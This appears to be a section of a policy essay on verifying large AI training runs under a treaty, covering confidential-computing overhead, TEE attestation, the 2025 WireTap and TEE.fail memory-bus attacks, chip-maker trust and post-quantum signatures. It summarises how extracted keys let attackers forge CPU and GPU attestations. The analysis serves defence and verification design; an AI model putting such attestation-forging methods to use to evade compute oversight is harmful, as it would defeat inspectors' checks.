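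Researchers could settle how much confidential computing slows large training runs by training the same model on the same machines with confidential mode on and off, tuning the software separately for each. They could start with one server and one 72-GPU rack, then repeat the test on about 1,000 GPUs and on several thousand. At each size they would report the time per step, the time to attest all the machines, and the time to recover from a failure. Ideally, the researchers wouldn't work for a company that sells confidential computing. If the slowdown stayed near 13% as the cluster grew, it would be a weak argument against attested frontier training. If it kept rising, a verifier would have to limit confidential mode to inference and smaller training jobs, or wait for hardware that connects servers without sending data through the CPU.

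## Whether an attestation can be believed when rivals own or make the chip

A signature shows only that whoever made it had the private key. A verifier can believe an attestation only if the key has never left the chip, the maker has certified only genuine chips, and nobody can calculate the key. Cloud customers usually assume all three, but rival states can't, because the state under inspection may own the building where the chips are kept, have legal power over the chip maker, or employ codebreakers who keep their discoveries secret.

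### An owner with physical access

Commercial TEEs defend mainly against hostile software. Their makers leave physical protection to the data centre, which uses guards, cameras and locked cages to keep strangers away from the machines, but a state under inspection employs those guards. Gloria Z expects that a state could fairly easily extract keys from today's chips, and argues that a treaty has to withstand physical attacks, hidden backdoors and collusion with the chip maker.

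Two research projects tested the physical protection in 2025. Their results appear in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs.

| | WireTap (September 2025) | TEE.fail (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems affected | Intel SGX on servers with older DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR5 memory |
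| Guarantee that failed | Secrecy of Intel's attestation keys | Secrecy of Intel's attestation keys, and of a program's keys on AMD |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Effect on GPU attestation | None reported | Broken through the CPU |

SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that TEE.fail matters more because it affects the newest confidential virtual machines from both Intel and AMD, including AMD processors with an extra defence against earlier attacks. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that they extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With this key they could sign attestations for unprotected software, and a verifier who followed every normal step would have accepted them. Earlier research had estimated that the equipment would cost about $170,000.

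The GPU's own key stayed secret, but the GPU's protection depends on the virtual machine that controls it, and a CPU attestation that can be forged is not evidence that this virtual machine is genuine. Chuang and colleagues presented an attestation report from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own GPU, and ran AI workloads outside any TEE while passing NVIDIA's attestation. They tested Intel and AMD processors, so the results don't show whether NVIDIA's Vera CPU has the same weakness.

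Intel and AMD replied that their products don't promise to prevent such attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix. Intel (2025) pointed to its 2021 paper describing the limits of its memory encryption. Against an attacker with physical access, the encryption provides limited secrecy and doesn't detect altered or replayed data. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position for the newer processors.

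The weakness exists because Intel gave up some safeguards to protect more memory. Earlier SGX chips protected at most 512 megabytes, while server chips protect up to a terabyte. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no firmware update can change the encryption circuits. The weakness will therefore last as long as the chips stay in use.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) rejects the companies' defence, because secure enclaves are supposed to resist attackers with physical access. The companies are right about what their documents promised, though many buyers expected more. A treaty inspector can't rely on either product, since neither company claims that its product can withstand the machine's owner. The Hacker News (2025) reports the recommendation to run the servers in physically secure places, but in an inspection the suspect would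 provide that security.

### Tying an attestation to a known data centre

An ordinary attestation identifies the software and the type of chip but not who has custody of the machine. The Ritual essay gives the example of Google, which publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines. Anyone could run that firmware on an Intel server at home, and the resulting attestation would look just like one from a Google data centre. Microsoft's and Amazon's attestations include the company's signature, and Google was reportedly working on something similar.

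Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, in *Mind the Gap*, use the term Proof of Cloud for cryptographic evidence that a protected workload is running on a known provider's hardware. Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsement, works as follows:

1. When the cloud company installs a server, the server generates an identity number.
2. The company confirms that the server belongs to its fleet and signs an endorsement of the number.
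3. The server includes the number in every attestation.
4. The verifier checks that the company has endorsed this number.

A factory reset gives the server a new number, which makes old endorsements useless. The Ritual essay reports that Intel hadn't yet released the tools for this scheme and that AMD had announced no equivalent.

Data Center Execution Assurance, from the research company Flashbots, uses two roots of trust, one belonging to the CPU maker and the other to the data centre's owner, whose server contains a TPM. The TPM and the confidential virtual machine record some of the same start-up measurements, so the verifier can check that they match. Time limits on the replies help expose an operator who forwards the challenge to a distant machine. On servers that the customer controls directly, the scheme also checks the hypervisor, which Intel's endorsement doesn't cover, but setup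 takes more work.

Both schemes rely on the cloud company to guard its machines and keep accurate records. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest operator could take an endorsed server out of the building. The server would keep producing valid evidence until the endorsement expired or the company updated its inventory.

These schemes make sense for a customer who trusts Google more than an unknown host. They add little when the data centre's owner is the party under inspection, because the owner would be vouching for itself. An inspector could instead watch the installation and sign the endorsement. If the endorsement expired every few weeks and the server also had to pass location checks, it would be hard for the owner to move the server unnoticed. But an owner who extracted the key without moving the server would still pass the checks.

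Some blockchain companies have formed an alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, which comes closer to an arms inspection. It plans to use three levels of evidence: human witnesses, TPM records and continuous monitoring. Only the witnesses were in use when the Ritual essay appeared. They confirm that a particular provider controls a particular machine, which is slow to do for a large fleet. An inspectorate could afford more witnesses than a group of start-ups, and it could send people the owner didn't choose.

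### Approved chips, seals and inspections

A stricter option is to accept attestations only from CPUs on an approved list. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists or location checks. Many of these networks had let anyone with a valid attestation join. According to the Ritual essay, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had admission rules beyond attestation or added some.

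A list also limits what a cheat can do with one stolen key. The cheat could otherwise sign for any number of imaginary servers, but a list ties each key to one known server, and the verifier would notice if the cheat declared more work than that server could perform. A key stolen from a listed chip still produces valid signatures, so the verifier also needs evidence that nobody has opened the machine.

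FIPS 140, the US standard under which the IBM 4758 was certified, grades this kind of protection. Level 2 requires tamper evidence, such as seals that break when someone opens the case. Level 3 also requires the device to erase its keys when someone opens a cover. Level 4 requires the device to detect penetration from any direction and to withstand abnormal voltage and temperature. No level certifies that a device is impossible to break into. A certificate also covers only the sealed module, which is usually much smaller and cooler than a GPU server.

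Seals reveal tampering only when someone inspects them. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day, so if inspectors checked the seals once a month, the owner could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP weeks before anyone noticed. Monthly checks might be enough for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, which the data centre would take 116 days to reach. Stricter limits would require live cameras or a tamper-responding enclosure such as the one in the flexHEG proposal.

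The protection required therefore depends on the adversary:

| Adversary | Physical access | Power over the chip maker | Protection that might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest employee of a cloud company | Brief, past guards and cameras | None | A commercial TEE in a guarded building |
| Company under its own country's law | Unrestricted, but staff may report it | Little | Approved chips, tamper-evident seals and surprise inspections |
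| State under a treaty | Unrestricted, with loyal staff | Legal power over makers on its territory | Tamper-responding hardware that both sides have examined, plus checks from outside the chip |

The 2025 results weaken attestation most in the case of the company in the middle row, because a business can easily afford $1,000 of equipment. The risk of exposure could still deter it. The Ritual essay points out that a physical attack in a large data centre needs several people who know what is happening, and any of them could talk. A state could choose a smaller and more loyal team and has less to fear from a court.

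### What a maker could sign

Seals don't help if the maker certifies a false chip. Gloria Z explains that anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle sign a valid report of any measurement without having the chip. The certificate chain for NVIDIA's GPUs ends at the company's own root key, and a maker that misused such a key could certify a GPU that doesn't exist.

How much inspectors need to worry about the chip's maker depends on who is inspecting whom. If US inspectors visited a Chinese company that used NVIDIA chips, they would have little reason to fear that NVIDIA had forged evidence for China, and would worry mainly about the chips' owner. If Chinese inspectors visited a US company with the same chips, both NVIDIA and the inspected company would be under US jurisdiction, so NVIDIA's signature alone would do little to reassure them. With Chinese chips, the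 positions would be reversed. A treaty that binds both states therefore needs evidence that each can accept from the other.

A government might also force a chipmaker to cooperate. The Ritual essay describes national security letters, which are US government demands for records that can bar the recipient from disclosing the demand. The government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The essay suggests that Intel and AMD have probably kept the root secrets of the CPUs they ship and that a government could demand them, though its author calls this speculative. National security letters cover only certain kinds of records, so a demand for signing keys would probably require another legal power. Even so, no company can credibly promise a foreign government that it will refuse a secret order from its own government.

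Chip makers do, however, have a commercial reason not to forge certificates. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, argues in a passage the essay quotes that if a cloud company stole customers' data on request, a single whistleblower could destroy its business. A chip maker caught forging certificates would face a similar loss. This is a good reason to expect makers to resist routine requests, but a weaker reason for confidence in a treaty, where a government might consider a company's sales less important than a lead in AI.

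Closed firmware makes such cooperation harder to detect. Google signs its firmware so that a customer can confirm it is the program Google intended to run. But Google hasn't published the source code, so the customer would have to reverse-engineer the program to learn what it does. Inspectors face the same problem with most of NVIDIA's firmware, even if they have audited every line of the developer's own software.

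### Relying less on the maker

The simplest way to reduce this dependence is to publish the design of the component that holds the keys. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a root of trust, and Gloria Z notes that open silicon has reached commercial products such as Chromebooks. Rival states could examine the same design files and agree on what the component should do, but they would still have to check that the factory built it that way.

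A physically unclonable function derives a chip's key from tiny manufacturing differences, such as which of two identically designed circuits runs faster. With 256 such pairs, a chip could derive 256 bits that are different on every chip but, after error correction, the same each time it starts. The factory never has to copy in a key, and the chip doesn't store one when it is off. Probing the circuits tends to destroy the differences. A key can still leak while the chip is using it, and someone has to record which public key belongs to which genuine chip.

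The Trustless TEE Initiative, a group of researchers and companies, is working on a signing chip of this kind. According to the Ritual essay, developing the signer is a four-year programme, and a complete TEE would first need a feasibility study.

States could also divide the power to certify keys. Suppose each chip has one key that the United States certifies and another that China certifies, and a valid attestation needs both signatures. A maker under US control could forge only the American signature. If both keys were in the same component, an owner who broke into it could steal both, so two separate security chips from different countries would be safer.

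Adding chips can make secrets harder to protect, as the Ritual essay explains for networks of TEEs. When several operators run the same work, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result, so each added operator improves integrity. But it also weakens secrecy, because every operator that holds the secret could leak it. A second security chip that sees a developer's weights would raise the same problem, so the designers should give it hashes instead of the weights wherever they can.

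Finally, inspectors could pick chips at random, take them apart and compare them with the agreed design. If a maker had altered 1% of a large delivery, a sample of 300 would probably include at least one altered chip:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

At $30,000 per GPU, this would destroy $9 million of hardware. If the maker had altered only 0.1% of the chips, the same sample would have a 26% chance of including an altered one. If the maker had altered every chip, the first one opened would contain the alteration, but inspectors would have to recognise it among the H100's 80 billion transistors. A small security chip would be far easier to examine. The Trustless TEE Initiative also plans to use an imaging method that leaves chips intact, so inspectors could check the same chips that later go into service.

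| Measure | What the verifier no longer has to take on trust | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Open design | The maker's description of the component | That the factory followed the design |
| Physically unclonable function | That the factory kept no copy of the key | The record of genuine chips, and the chip's behaviour while it signs |
| Keys from several parties | That any one certifier is honest | That the certifiers don't collude and the owner can't extract every key |
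| Destructive sampling | That most chips match the design | The chips nobody opened, and the handling of certificates |

The measures work best in combination. Inspecting a sample of chips reveals little without a published design to compare them against, and even a perfect chip doesn't help if someone can issue a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist. Apple instead controls the hardware, its installation and its operation itself. This leaves fewer gaps between suppliers, but as Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out, outsiders can't independently verify the process.

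### Cryptography that cannot be replaced

Chips stay in use for years, and some of their cryptography cannot be updated, including the first signature check in secure boot. If an attacker learned to forge that kind of signature, the chip would accept hostile firmware.

Firmware can add a new algorithm for signing attestations, but the chip's old key normally has to certify the new key. If the old algorithm has already been broken, an attacker can forge that certificate too. The owner and the verifier have to switch before the old algorithm is broken, or enrol each chip again in person. Petrie's proposed off-switches would be an extreme case of this problem, because each of thousands of blocks would have a permanent public key and checking circuit.

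The problem became more urgent in December 2026. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a joint statement by three US agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

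The agencies didn't name the weakened systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the common P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. The agencies told operators to look for curves other than P-384 and P-521 but didn't single out RSA, an older signature method. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so leaving one out doesn't mean it is insecure.

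*Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier has since heard from a reliable source that P-256 is broken, though Schneier didn't know the details. This evidence is second-hand, but it makes Valsorda's reading more likely.

Intel's SGX and TDX attestations use P-256 signatures, while AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's GPU reports use P-384. An attacker who could work out P-256 private keys from public ones could forge Intel attestations without touching a server. Valsorda considers P-384 only a possible stopgap. Many of the mathematical proofs that could replace attestation also use elliptic curves in their commitments, and the NSA's list includes a type of curve common in such systems. Breaking such a curve could let a developer prove false statements.

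Older records would be safer than new ones if the developer had published their hashes before the signatures could be forged. A Merkle root published in 2026 would still let a verifier check in 2030 that the log had not been changed, even if anyone could forge the signatures by then. A record whose hash the developer had not published would lose its value, because the developer could have written it later.

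### Signatures made from hashes

For firmware, the NSA favours signatures that depend only on a hash function. To sign a single bit this way, the maker creates two random secrets, *a*₀ and *a*₁, and publishes their hashes. It reveals *a*₀ to sign a 0, or *a*₁ to sign a 1, and anyone can hash the revealed secret and compare the result with the published hash. Each pair can be used only once, because signing both a 0 and a 1 would reveal both secrets and let anyone forge either signature. Practical schemes such as LMS use more compact one-time keys and join many of them in a Merkle tree with a single public root.

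These hash-based signature schemes suit a maker that signs a few firmware versions a year and can use secure hardware to keep count of the keys it has used. They are riskier for a GPU that signs thousands of attestations, because an owner who reset the GPU's counter could make it reuse a key. Chips can therefore use hash-based signatures for the permanent start-up check and a more flexible scheme for attestation.

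The US Department of War requires all its systems to support post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030 and to use it by the end of 2031, with some exceptions. A verification chip designed now might not be widespread until the early 2030s, so one that supports only elliptic-curve cryptography could be out of date by then.

### The lattice results of November 2026

ML-DSA is the leading general-purpose post-quantum signature scheme. Its security depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) notes that some systems have begun to use ML-DSA to sign software and certificates, the two uses of signatures that attestation needs most.

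On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems of the kind behind ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, gives its running time as roughly:

*n*^(*c* × log *n*)

Here *n* measures the size of the lattice's repeating structure, and *c* is constant as long as the number of components in the lattice stays fixed. In a simplified comparison with *c* = 1 and logarithms to base 2, doubling *n* from 512 to 1,024 raises the work for an attack that takes 2ⁿ operations from 2⁵¹² to 2¹⁰²⁴, but for one that takes *n*^(log *n*) operations, only from 2⁸¹ to 2¹⁰⁰. Making the structure larger would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had expected.

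The real algorithm has enormous hidden overhead, and at the sizes in use it is slower than older attacks. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. ML-DSA also keeps *n* at 256 and becomes stronger by adding components, so the algorithm's advantage doesn't grow in the same way. Anthropic found no better attack on any mainstream lattice system using ordinary computers. CIRG mentions other researchers' work that, in theory, slightly improves such attacks on structured lattices.

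NIST (2026), the US standards agency, responded that it remains confident in its post-quantum standards and wants organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the transition to them. CIRG agrees that the transition should continue and expects the new attack to improve. It recommends using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and building systems whose owners can replace a scheme quickly.

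A chip could follow this advice by signing each attestation with both ML-DSA and an older method, so that a forger would have to break both. The strongest version of ML-DSA has signatures of 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 bytes for P-384. The extra size hardly matters for an attestation sent once per session, but ML-DSA also needs a larger circuit to check signatures, which would matter in a design with thousands of small security blocks.

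Quick replacement is the hardest part of the advice to follow in silicon. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using an AI model had significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature standard. No production system was affected, but a chip maker that had built HAWK permanently into its start-up check would have had to replace the chips. Because AI is finding such weaknesses more often, designers should make as little of the cryptography permanent as possible and prefer hash-based signatures for that part.

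Homomorphic encryption may lose more of its safety margin than signatures do. Most practical schemes depend on Ring-LWE, and CIRG lists some versions of it among the problems that the new algorithm attacks. These schemes commonly use values of *n* between 4,096 and 65,536, much larger than ML-DSA's 256, and the algorithm's advantage grows with *n*. CIRG doesn't estimate the resources an attack would need at those sizes. An attacker would still need a large quantum computer, so the result doesn't expose anyone's encrypted prompts now.

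But encryption has to stay secure for longer than a signature. An eavesdropper can store encrypted data for decades and decrypt them once an attack becomes practical, whereas a verifier can stop accepting an old signature scheme. This matters little for test questions that an auditor hides for a week, but more for model weights or private conversations. Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating pattern. However, unstructured lattices are less efficient, and homomorphic encryption is already too slow for large models.

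### Tests that could change minds

A blind trial could address the dispute over whether sealed chips can be trusted in their owners' hands. An independent laboratory could seal 20 AI servers and give a team with a state's resources several months to extract the keys from ten of them. Inspectors would then examine all 20 without knowing which ten the team had attacked. If they identified exactly those ten, a 1 in 184,756 chance by guessing, people who want to keep verification outside the chip would have good reason to trust sealed chips between inspections. If the team extracted keys and the inspectors couldn't tell which servers had been attacked, supporters of sealed hardware would have to treat its signatures as supplementary evidence.

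Intel, AMD or NVIDIA could win over some sceptics of commercial TEEs by announcing that a new product is meant to resist attacks by its owner, paying independent teams to attack it and publishing the results. As long as the makers exclude physical attacks from their security promises, it is hard to argue that a treaty should assume their products can withstand them.

To test whether tampering by a chip's maker can be detected, a factory could mix a few secretly altered chips into a batch built from an open design, and laboratories from rival states could try to find them by sampling and imaging. The same laboratories could also certify a set of chips together, after which each would try to forge an attestation without the other's help. If they found the altered chips and failed to forge an attestation, that would answer the strongest objection to relying on a foreign chip. If they missed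 the altered chips, even supporters of purpose-built hardware would need checks that don't depend on who made it.

A replacement drill would test whether a data centre could recover from a failure of its chips' cryptography. Engineers would assume that the signature algorithm on 1,000 installed chips had failed overnight, and try to restore trustworthy attestations without relying on the old keys. They would count how many chips they could re-enrol on site and how many they had to replace, and measure how long the data centre went without evidence that an inspector could accept.
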